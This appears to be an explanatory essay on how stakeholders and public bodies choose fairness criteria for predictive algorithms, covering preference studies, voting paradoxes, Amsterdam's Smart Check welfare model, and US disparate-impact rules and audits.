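In *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems*, Cheng, Bullock and colleagues (2021) interviewed eight social work students and four parents about a tool that predicts which children are at risk. For each of five features, including the child's age and the family's race, they asked whether a fair algorithm must ignore the feature, whether it must flag the same share of each group, and whether it must be equally accurate for each group at identifying high-risk and low-risk cases, a criterion called equalised odds.

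Each question therefore received 60 answers. Forty supported equalised odds, 26 supported statistical parity and 25 supported ignoring the feature. Because 40 and 26 total 66, participants must have endorsed both equalised odds and parity for the same feature at least six times. No useful tool can satisfy both when base rates differ, but participants answered a separate yes-or-no question about each, so they did not have to choose. Many also said they would accept unequal accuracy if equalising it would make the tool less accurate overall, which suggests that their support for equalised odds was a preference rather than a strict requirement.

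The best-known result in favour of statistical parity comes from Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019), *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*. They recruited 100 people online for a case about predicting crime and another 100 for a case about skin cancer. In each of up to 20 rounds, participants saw ten imaginary people, with their true outcomes and two algorithms' predictions for them, and said which algorithm was more discriminatory. After each answer, a program picked the next pair of algorithms to narrow down which criterion best fitted that participant's choices. Statistical parity best fitted the choices of 80 per cent of participants in the crime case and 73 per cent in the cancer case.

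The design may have favoured parity. Each pair of algorithms had the same overall accuracy, so participants never had to give up accuracy for equal rates. The main test also left out equal false positive rates, which were central to ProPublica's complaint about COMPAS. And parity was the easiest criterion to judge in a picture of ten people, because participants only had to count the flags.

When Srivastava and colleagues showed participants the calculated measures on screen, parity still fitted the choices of 17 of 20 people in the crime case but only 9 of 20 in the cancer case. The paper treats this as majority support in both cases, although 9 of 20 is not a majority. In a separate survey, participants chose between more accurate and more equal algorithms, and put more weight on accuracy when the stakes were higher. One participant in the study asked, "is it discriminatory to predict correctly?"

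Later researchers explained the criteria to participants and let them choose directly. They also offered criteria that compare individuals, which proved popular, and parity was no longer the top choice. This does not show that public opinion changed between 2019 and 2026, because the later studies concerned other decisions, and choosing a criterion for a bank is a different task from identifying the more discriminatory of two pictures.

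### Understanding the rule and accepting its results

People may approve of a criterion because they have misunderstood it. *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics* (Saha, Schumann and colleagues, 2020) tested how well 147 people understood statistical parity, which was explained to them as a rule for decisions such as hiring. One of the nine questions was whether the rule always lets a manager make offers only to the most qualified applicants. The average score was 6.2. People who relied on their own ideas of fairness instead of the rule averaged 4.9, compared with 7.1 for those who said they had applied only the rule.

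In a second survey, 349 people each read one of four fairness rules. The hardest to understand was equal opportunity stated in terms of false negatives, meaning qualified applicants who do not get an offer. Equal false negative rates are mathematically the same as equal true positive rates, so a survey could state the same rule in terms of qualified applicants who do get an offer, and might get different answers. People with lower comprehension scores also tended to object less to their rule, so a high approval rating could mean that the explanation failed.

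Even someone who understands a criterion may dislike its results. Cheng and colleagues asked mainly about principles, while Srivastava and colleagues showed people predictions and inferred a principle from their reactions. To learn whether residents support a bail policy, a court would have to show them the rule and the number of people each option would jail or release.

Stevenson and Mayson avoided fairness criteria altogether when they asked people to choose between being the victim of a crime and spending time in jail. From the answers one can estimate how much time in jail people consider as bad as a given crime. If that time is v days, and a court is considering detaining someone for d days who has a probability p of committing the crime, detention prevents more harm than it causes only if

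p × v > d, or p > d/v

Suppose people think a burglary is as bad as 60 days in jail. Holding a defendant for 30 days is worthwhile only if the risk of burglary during that time is above 50 per cent. If they think a burglary is only as bad as 20 days in jail, no risk is high enough. This formula counts jail as a harm even to people who would have committed the crime, whereas the earlier threshold formula counted no harm from correct decisions.

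People can answer Stevenson and Mayson's question without knowing statistics, and their answers bear directly on where a court should set its threshold. The answers are less useful for choosing a criterion. If a day in jail is equally bad for everyone, they support one threshold for all defendants, even if the groups' error rates then differ. If detention does more damage in some communities, as Zhang argues, researchers would need to find out how much more. Many respondents may also misjudge how bad jail is because they have never been there.

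### Negotiating in small groups

When people disagree, someone has to turn their answers into one decision. In *EARN Fairness*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025) let participants try to do this themselves. The name stands for the four steps: explain, ask, review and negotiate.

Eighteen people without a background in AI took part in the study, which used the same kind of credit model as the 2026 study. A researcher worked with each person individually, helping them explore eight criteria with an interactive program that explained the criteria in words, charts and individual cases. The researcher then asked which three criteria they liked most, why they chose them and how large a gap they would accept. Seven people put conditional statistical parity first, six put counterfactual fairness first, and nobody put statistical parity first.

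The researchers then formed three teams of six, mixing people with different preferences, though one member of the third team did not attend. Each team reviewed the criteria and negotiated until every member approved a result.

The first team decided mainly by majority vote. It eliminated the least popular criteria and then split three to three between conditional statistical parity and counterfactual fairness. One member worried that looking only at individuals would neglect inequality in society, while another objected to favouring an applicant because of their group. The team agreed to apply conditional statistical parity first and to use counterfactual fairness if an individual complained.

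In the second team, every member explained their choices and nobody changed their mind. They then tried voting but would accept only a unanimous result, so the vote failed too. They settled on combining conditional statistical parity with two individual criteria, counterfactual fairness and consistency. In the third team's debate, a few members did most of the talking. The team ranked counterfactual fairness first and conditional statistical parity second.

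All three teams settled on combinations of the same two criteria, though in different orders. They could do so partly because the two criteria are compatible. If ratings depended only on an applicant's job and savings, people with the same job and savings would get the same rating whatever their group, and changing someone's gender on the form would not affect their rating. Calibration and equal error rates, by contrast, generally cannot both hold when base rates differ. The teams also consisted entirely of potential borrowers, whereas a lender might have refused to ignore information that predicts repayment.

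The compromises left important choices open. One participant had warned that age affects credit history and employment, so comparing only people with similar histories could hide a disadvantage to the young. The teams also had to agree on criteria but not on how large a gap between groups to allow, although their members' individual limits had ranged from 0 to 30 per cent.

### A majority against every criterion

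Now suppose that a county must choose one criterion for its bail tool and consults three groups with one vote each:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants | Equal error rates | Statistical parity | Calibration |
| Officials | Calibration | Equal error rates | Statistical parity |
| Community group | Statistical parity | Calibration | Equal error rates |

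Defendants and officials prefer equal error rates to parity. Defendants and the community group prefer parity to calibration. But officials and the community group prefer calibration to equal error rates. Whichever criterion the county adopts, two of the three groups would prefer the same alternative. Each group's ranking makes sense, yet the majority's preferences form a cycle, which is known as Condorcet's paradox after the eighteenth-century mathematician who described it.

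If the county votes on two criteria and then puts the winner against the third, the order decides the result:

| First vote | Winner | Opponent in the second vote | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal error rates or parity | Equal error rates | Calibration | Calibration |
| Parity or calibration | Parity | Equal error rates | Equal error rates |
| Calibration or equal error rates | Calibration | Parity | Parity |

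The criterion that enters last always wins, so an official who sets the agenda can choose the outcome without changing anyone's vote.

A Borda count avoids the problem of order by giving points for each place in a ranking. *EARN Fairness* included one as a fallback in case negotiation failed. WeBuildAI, a framework that Min Kyung Lee and colleagues developed for distributing donated food, also uses this method. Donors, recipient organisations and others involved help to build models of their own preferences. When a donation arrives, each model ranks the possible recipients, and a Borda count combines the rankings into a recommendation. Participants therefore vote through their models on who should get the food, without having to agree on a fairness criterion.

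A Borda count gives two points for a first choice and one for a second. In the county's case, every criterion gets three points if each group has one vote. If there are instead nine defendants, eight officials and seven community members, each with one vote, equal error rates wins with 26 points to 23 for each of the others. But 15 of the 24 voters prefer calibration to equal error rates, and calibration would have won if the county had left parity off the list. So whoever chooses the options can still change the result of a Borda count, even though nobody can change it by setting the order of votes.

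Rankings also leave out how strongly people feel. *Aggregating Concepts of Fairness and Accuracy in Prediction Algorithms* (2025) uses a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi to argue that any trade-off between accuracy and fairness must take the form of a weighted sum. One could combine people's ratings in the same way. Suppose the three groups score the criteria out of ten:

| | Equal error rates | Statistical parity | Calibration |
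|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Officials | 6 | 0 | 10 |
| Community group | 0 | 10 | 3 |
| Total | 16 | 14 | 13 |

The equal error rates criterion wins, and the ranking cannot be circular because each criterion has a single total. But if the community group's scores count double, parity wins with 24 points against 16 for each of the others. Someone has to choose the weights and decide whether a ten from an official means the same as a ten from a defendant.

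Researchers can also estimate weights from people's judgements. *Fairness Perceptions in Regression-based Predictive Models* (2025) does this for an organ transplant tool, using ratings from 75 people to learn one "social preference" over three criteria. Such an average can hide disagreement. If half the participants care only about parity and half only about error rates, the result may look the same as if everyone wanted a mixture of the two.

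Deliberation can remove a voting cycle without making anyone give up their first choice. Suppose the groups come to see the criteria as points on a line, with calibration at one end, parity at the other and equal error rates as the compromise between them. The community group still wants parity most but now ranks equal error rates second. Equal error rates then beats parity with the votes of defendants and officials, and calibration with the votes of defendants and the community group. The economist Duncan Black showed in the 1940s that majority voting produces a stable winner whenever an odd number of voters rank the options along a shared line.

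Discussion does not always have this effect, as the second EARN team found. It may work better if the groups can add options, such as detaining fewer people, because some of their disagreement may be about who is harmed by jail.

If the circle remains, the county needs a rule for ending it. Drawing the order of votes by lot would stop officials from picking the winner but leave the result to chance. Keeping the current criterion unless all three groups agree on a replacement would favour calibration, which ordinary training tends to produce. A fixed date for a new vote would at least let the dissatisfied majority try again. The county should adopt the rule before it collects the rankings, because afterwards each group can work out which rule would make its criterion win.

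## What has happened when public bodies chose a criterion?

In 2019 officials in Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to help decide whose application for welfare benefits the city should investigate. They had reason to be careful, because the Dutch state had used an algorithm to create risk profiles of parents who claimed childcare benefits, and over six years it wrongly accused nearly 35,000 of them of fraud. Most of those accused were migrants or the children of migrants. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) recounts that the national government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Amsterdam tested its own model for bias, chose a fairness criterion and gave the code to journalists at Lighthouse Reports. At their request, the city also ran further tests on records it could not lawfully release.

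Until then, a caseworker had read every application and passed suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank statements, summon applicants or visit their homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. Smart Check would take over the first screening. It calculated a score from 15 facts, such as a person's assets and earlier benefits, and flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. It did not use gender or nationality as inputs. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find more errors and save €2.4 million a year.

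### Four verdicts on one model

A positive, in this case, is an application worth investigating, whether because of fraud or a mistake in the paperwork. Lighthouse Reports published these figures for the first version of the model:

| Quantity compared | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants | Who fares worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% | Non-Dutch |
| False discovery rate: share of flagged people wrongly flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% | Dutch |
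| False positive share: wrongly flagged people as a share of all applicants | 13.70% | 17.68% | Non-Dutch |
| False positive rate: share of harmless applicants wrongly flagged | 25.86% | 43.88% | Non-Dutch |

Converting the percentages into numbers of people makes it easier to see why the verdicts differ. Of every 1,000 Dutch applicants, the model flagged 346, 137 of them wrongly. Of every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, it flagged 530, 177 of them wrongly. A flag was therefore slightly more reliable for a non-Dutch applicant. But the figures also imply that only about 403 of the 1,000 non-Dutch applicants were not worth investigating, compared with about 530 of the Dutch. The non-Dutch group had more wrong flags spread over fewer such people, so applicants who were not worth investigating were more likely to be flagged if they were non-Dutch.

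The implied base rates, 47 per cent for Dutch applicants and 60 per cent for the others, are far above the 7 per cent of beneficiaries whom caseworkers normally flagged. This is probably because the city drew its data from 3,400 past investigations, so most of the people in it had already aroused suspicion. The city also admitted that its staff had to use their own judgement to label a case "investigation-worthy". If they judged foreigners' mistakes more harshly, the base rates would partly reflect that harshness.

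Amsterdam chose to equalise the false positive share. Officials reasoned that a needless investigation harms the person investigated, so each group should carry the same burden of such investigations. They rejected the false discovery rate because they thought it measured the efficiency of the predictions and neglected the overall effect on vulnerable groups.

The false positive share equals (1 − p) × FPR, where p is the base rate and FPR is the false positive rate. Two groups with different base rates can therefore have the same share but different false positive rates. If the city had reduced the non-Dutch share to 13.70 per cent, a harmless non-Dutch applicant would still have had a 34 per cent chance of being flagged, against 26 per cent for a harmless Dutch applicant. The city's criterion suits someone who worries about how much needless suspicion falls on a community, but is less suitable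 for someone who thinks every harmless applicant should run the same risk of being flagged.

The choice of criterion also affects how serious the problem looks. Lighthouse Reports found that people without Dutch citizenship were 30 per cent more likely to be wrongly selected, which matches the gap in the false positive share. Among applicants who did not need investigating, the gap was 70 per cent.

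### The same city, another criterion

*The Fairness Handbook* (2022), the City of Amsterdam's manual for its staff, includes a decision tree from the University of Chicago that leads the user to a criterion through a series of questions. These include whether the intervention will punish or help people and whether the user trusts the recorded outcomes. For punitive interventions, the last question is which people the user is most concerned about. The answer "everyone" leads to the false positive share, "people who receive the intervention" to the false discovery rate, and "people who should not have received it" to the false positive rate.

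Amsterdam's data scientists used the same tree for a model that ranks reports of illegal holiday rentals, and chose the false positive rate. They explain on a City of Amsterdam blog that an investigation burdens the resident, so the city should investigate only when necessary. That argument applies at least as well to welfare applicants. The tree organises the decision, but to answer its last question, users must make the moral judgement they might have hoped to get from it.

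The false positive share can be more practical than the false positive rate because it requires less information. To calculate the rate, an auditor needs to know how many of the people the model did not flag were harmless, and a city that investigates only flagged applications does not learn this. The share requires only the number of wrong flags and the size of the group. The handbook mentions this advantage, but the reason officials gave for Smart Check was the harm to applicants.

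The handbook is less reliable on other criteria. It gives the formula for equalised odds as true positives divided by all positive predictions, which is the formula for positive predictive value. A civil servant who followed it would be testing predictive parity instead.

### Reweighting and a reversed bias

The city tried the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and staff rechecked the flagged ones at no risk to the applicants. Besides the gap by citizenship, the city found that the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14 per cent more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which few organisations do before introducing a model. The caseworkers instead wrongly flagged women and Dutch citizens more often.

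The city reweighted its training data to correct the model. Suppose the data contain 1,000 Western applicants, of whom 400 were worth investigating, and 1,000 non-Western applicants, of whom 600 were. In the standard version of this method, each of the 400 counts as 1.25 people and each of the 600 as about 0.83, so that both groups contribute 500. Among applicants not worth investigating, each Western applicant counts as about 0.83 people and each non-Western applicant as 1.25. A model trained on the weighted data is less likely to treat facts correlated with nationality as signs of a faulty application.

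On the old applications, the method gave Western and non-Western applicants almost the same false positive share. But the gap in false discovery rates grew substantially. The first model had already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and this difference grew too. The city had not checked parents. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that correcting for one characteristic could leave or create unfairness along others, such as against migrant women.

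Reducing bias by one definition does not always increase it by another, although Lighthouse Reports concludes that it does. The impossibility theorems do not imply that every move towards one criterion is a move away from another. If the city had randomly discarded 22.5 per cent of the first model's flags on non-Dutch applicants, the false positive shares would have matched, the gaps in flagging rates and false positive rates would have narrowed, and the false discovery rates would not have changed. However, the city would have missed about 80 more faulty applications per 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, and only non-Dutch applicants would have had flags discarded at random.

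In 2023 the city tried the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 new applications, this time with real consequences. The bias reversed, and the model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men. Nobody has established why, but reweighting fits a model to one set of files, so the correction can overshoot if later applicants differ from earlier ones.

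Chance may also have played a part. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 98 women and 80 men, a difference of about 22 per cent. Even if women and men were equally likely to be wrongly flagged, a gap at least that large would appear about one time in six. A pilot of this size can reveal a very large bias but can't rule out a moderate one.

### Did the pilot work?

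The city and the journalists disagree about how well the model performed. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, a research platform that carries the city's account, the final evaluation found that the model appeared to do better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports found that the number of investigations rose and that the chance of an investigation finding a problem barely changed. If both of Lighthouse's findings are right, the number of false positives must have risen. The two accounts must therefore rely on different figures or comparisons.

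They also differ on the pilot's dates. Openresearch.amsterdam gives April to August 2023, Lighthouse Reports gives June to August, and the entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, gives April to July. Lighthouse Reports adds that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the two could not be compared, whereas the Pulitzer Center's article describes a human reviewing the same applications alongside the model. The model may have run beside the caseworkers in spring and replaced them in June, which would explain much of the disagreement, but this is a guess.

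The journalists' account is better documented because they published the counts behind it. But those counts came from the city, which could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results. Lighthouse Reports thinks the extra investigations happened simply because the threshold was set too low. More than half of the cases in the training data were worth investigating, so a threshold suited to that data would flag too many ordinary applicants. Raising the threshold could have fixed that problem, but not necessarily the reversed bias.

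### Asked about a design, answering about the system

In late 2021, officials presented Smart Check to the Participation Council, which advised the city on welfare and consisted of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. They explained the model's purpose, its data and variables, the bias analysis and the effect on the city's work. In March 2022, after two more meetings, the council advised the city to stop the project. It objected to variables such as year of birth and to the lack of democratic control. It also argued that only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent, so processing everyone's personal data to find them was disproportionate.

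The city removed age and some other variables and continued. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the council would ever have approved, because he thought its members felt too strongly about the benefits system and feared another scandal. That may be true, but the objection about proportionality does not depend on those feelings, and it would apply equally to a model that satisfied every fairness criterion.

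Officials wanted to know how to improve their design, while the council thought that the city should not build it. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that anyone asked council members to choose between the false positive share and the false positive rate. They could not have seen the most relevant figures, because the city's analysts found the strong bias against migrants only in May 2022, two months after the council gave its advice. That month the city also published its handbook, which recommends simulating different outcomes and discussing them with a representative sample of the people affected.

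Asking about the criterion earlier would not have satisfied the council, but it might have helped applicants willing to accept some kind of screening. Asking earlier about the purpose would have mattered more. De Zwart suggested that the city build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to benefits but do not apply. It might use many of the same records, and a false positive would lead to an unnecessary letter instead of a visit from an investigator.

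According to Openresearch.amsterdam, citizen participation played a crucial role. Participation did change the variables, but by the standard of accountability for reasonableness, the city did far better at publishing its methods than at giving the people affected a way to overturn them. The project ended twenty months after the council gave its advice.

### Who ended it, and why

In October 2023 Amsterdam's audit office recommended that the city's executive decide for itself whether algorithms were fair, and discuss with the elected city council how certain it should be that a model is free of bias. The executive accepted both recommendations in its formal reply, *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023), and promised to hold the discussion in the first half of 2024.

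In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project because the city could not be certain of preventing discrimination. De Zwart had recommended stopping it earlier that month, and added that the city had not shown that the algorithm was useful enough to justify the risk. De Koning's team had wanted perhaps another year of testing. Early in 2024 council members studied the evaluation and held a technical session on how the model worked, and on 17 April they agreed with the alderman.

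The outcome thus depended on how much proof of fairness the city demanded, not on which criterion it applied. A pilot of 1,600 applications could not have proved fairness with certainty under any criterion. The caseworkers could not meet that standard either. The city's own test had found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch citizens more often, but Amsterdam went back to them. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, called this "a bit like no decision".

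The city has not run an equivalent test on the human process. *Afdoening motie*, a draft letter from the City of Amsterdam to its council, lists the safeguards against bias in handling applications: a second employee checks every decision, staff can take a course on prejudice, and nobody asks applicants about their religion or origin. These precautions are sensible, but none would show whether women still face more of the needless investigations. By 2025 the city had repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias in the welfare process.

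### A rule of thumb from 1978

American employers work under a criterion that federal agencies wrote long before anyone built a hiring algorithm. In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the law against job discrimination, issued the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures together with other agencies. Under their four-fifths rule, officials compare each group's selection rate with the highest one:

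selection rate of the group / highest selection rate ≥ 0.8

If a firm hires 50 of 100 male applicants and 38 of 100 female applicants, the ratio of the women's hiring rate to the men's is 0.76, and the firm may have to explain the gap. It can still win the case by showing that its test is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The rule is therefore a way to decide which gaps need an explanation, much as Fleisher would treat a fairness criterion, and not a definition of discrimination.

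As the rule spread, people often dropped the second step. Hertweck and colleagues cite research showing that vendors of hiring software treat four fifths as a hard limit. A vendor that does so may adjust a good, justified test or sell a useless one that scores 0.81. The City of Amsterdam's data scientists also used the number. They write in their introduction to bias that a 20 per cent difference has been enough in past cases to conclude there was discrimination. For the holiday rental model, they then applied the rule to false positive rates, accepting any ratio between 0.8 and 1.25.

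The number means something different when applied to errors. With the same tolerance, the first version of Smart Check would have failed on the false positive share, where the ratio of the Dutch applicants' figure to the non-Dutch applicants' was 0.77, and more clearly on the false positive rate, where it was 0.59. It would have passed on the false discovery rate, where the ratio was 0.84 with the smaller figure as the numerator. The handbook sensibly advises staff to set their own threshold for each use.

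Even for hiring, the result depends on whether one counts passes or rejections. Suppose a screening tool passes 95 per cent of men and 90 per cent of women. The ratio of women's pass rate to men's is about 0.95, well within the rule. But the tool rejects 10 per cent of women and 5 per cent of men, so a woman is twice as likely to be rejected.

### Audits without a pass mark

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to conduct a bias audit before screening people with AI, according to Lighthouse Reports. The law, Local Law 144, calls for an independent auditor and a published summary of the results. The main figure is the impact ratio, the same fraction used in the four-fifths rule. For tools that produce scores, auditors replace the selection rate with the share of a group that scores above the median. They calculate the ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations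 of the two.

The city specified what to measure but set no minimum. An employer whose tool has an impact ratio of 0.5 for Black women can publish that figure and, under this law, keep using the tool. One defense of setting no minimum is that a low ratio may have a good explanation, and applicants or courts can draw their own conclusions. They can do so only if employers publish the figures. A tool that scored people at random could also do well in this audit, as in other bias audits.

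Lucas Wright and colleagues reported in 2024 that student investigators had searched the websites of 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that the law requires for applicants. The law covers only tools that replace a human decision or substantially assist it, and employers judge for themselves whether their tools qualify. An outsider who finds no audit therefore cannot tell whether the employer has no such tool, has decided that the law does not apply, or has ignored it.

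Enforcement has not resolved this uncertainty. In December 2025 New York's state comptroller reported that the city department responsible for the law had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. Unlike Amsterdam, New York City wrote its criterion into law, but for most employers no one outside the company can see the result.

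### The federal retreat

The four-fifths rule belongs to the doctrine of disparate impact, under which an employer can be liable for a practice that disproportionately excludes one group, even if nobody intended that effect. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing this kind of liability. The order's stated reason was that it pushes employers to consider race in order to balance their numbers. That September the EEOC told its offices to close complaints based only on disparate impact.

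The law firm Ogletree Deakins counts ten actions on the EEOC's agenda. The agency took the first on 6 July 2026, when it withdrew 1979 guidelines on affirmative action. It also plans to rescind the interpretive parts of the Uniform Guidelines. According to the National Law Review, the agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, effective January 2027, but the agency had not issued one when the article appeared. The EEOC has stated that the change would not affect how other agencies interpret the Uniform Guidelines.

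Constangy's *The Big Ten* lists a separate plan to drop the record-keeping requirements related to the guidelines. In July the EEOC (2026) also proposed to end the EEO-1 to EEO-6 reports, in which employers and other organisations report their workforce's make-up by race and sex. The commissioners voted two to one to publish that proposal. The law firm Seyfarth points out that the vote only opened a public comment period, so the duty to report continued.

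Disparate impact would remain unlawful if the guidelines were rescinded. Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII, the main statute on job discrimination, in 1991. In its regulatory plan, the EEOC acknowledges that Title VII lets it make binding regulations only on procedure, record-keeping and reporting. Workers could still sue, and judges could still look at selection rates. New York's audits are based on the city's own law. Employers would lose the EEOC's endorsement of a particular number, and of a particular way to justify a test that falls below it.

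### When elected officials reverse the choice

In Amsterdam the reversal was more democratic than the original choice. Officials had worked on Smart Check for years before members of the city council learned of it in March 2023, only weeks before the pilot. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, felt that the council was "being informed" rather than asked. Officials had settled on the false positive share without a vote. An alderman who answers to the council decided to stop Smart Check, and the council then examined the evidence and agreed. If elected representatives had been unable to undo the choice, it would have been harder to justify to the people investigated under it.

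The American case is more mixed. Voters elected a president who opposes disparate-impact liability, and agencies may withdraw guidelines that agencies wrote. Both facts favour the reversal, as does the fact that its opponents can understand and answer the objection that the doctrine encourages racial balancing. They can reply that the four-fifths rule sets no quota, since an employer may keep a test that fails the rule if the test is valid. Supporters of the order can point to the vendors who treat the rule as a fixed limit anyway.

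The argument against it is that a president who tells agencies not to enforce part of a statute achieves some of what repeal would, without asking Congress. Every agency has to set priorities, but setting aside a whole category of complaints goes further than choosing the most serious ones. The composition of the EEOC raises a similar dispute. *EEOC Advances Employer-Friendly Regulatory Agenda Under New Majority* in Today's General Counsel reports that Trump removed two Democratic commissioners, which left the agency without a quorum for much of 2025, until a new Republican appointment restored it. The Supreme Court has since confirmed that presidents may remove certain officials without cause. People who think agencies should follow elections will see this as accountability, while those who want a fairness criterion to outlast a change of government will see the loss of a safeguard.

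Neither election settled which criterion is right. A later one may bring in people who disagree, so it matters whether a reversal leaves them able to reopen the question. Commissioner Kotagal, who defended collecting demographic data, made this a point of dispute at the EEOC. The EEO reports do not show who applied for a job, so nobody can calculate a selection rate from them alone, but they can suggest where to investigate. If employers also stop keeping the other records, a future commission that wanted to revive the four-fifths rule would first have to rebuild the evidence.

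Amsterdam's figures remain public, and a later council could start from them, but it will not have the help of the welfare recipients' own advisers, the Participation Council. The city council abolished that body on 24 January 2024, three months before the final vote on Smart Check. According to the City of Amsterdam's decision, *Besluit van de raad van de gemeente Amsterdam tot intrekking* (2024), an evaluation had found that the system was not working properly. The city promised to consult organisations that represent recipients until a new system is ready.
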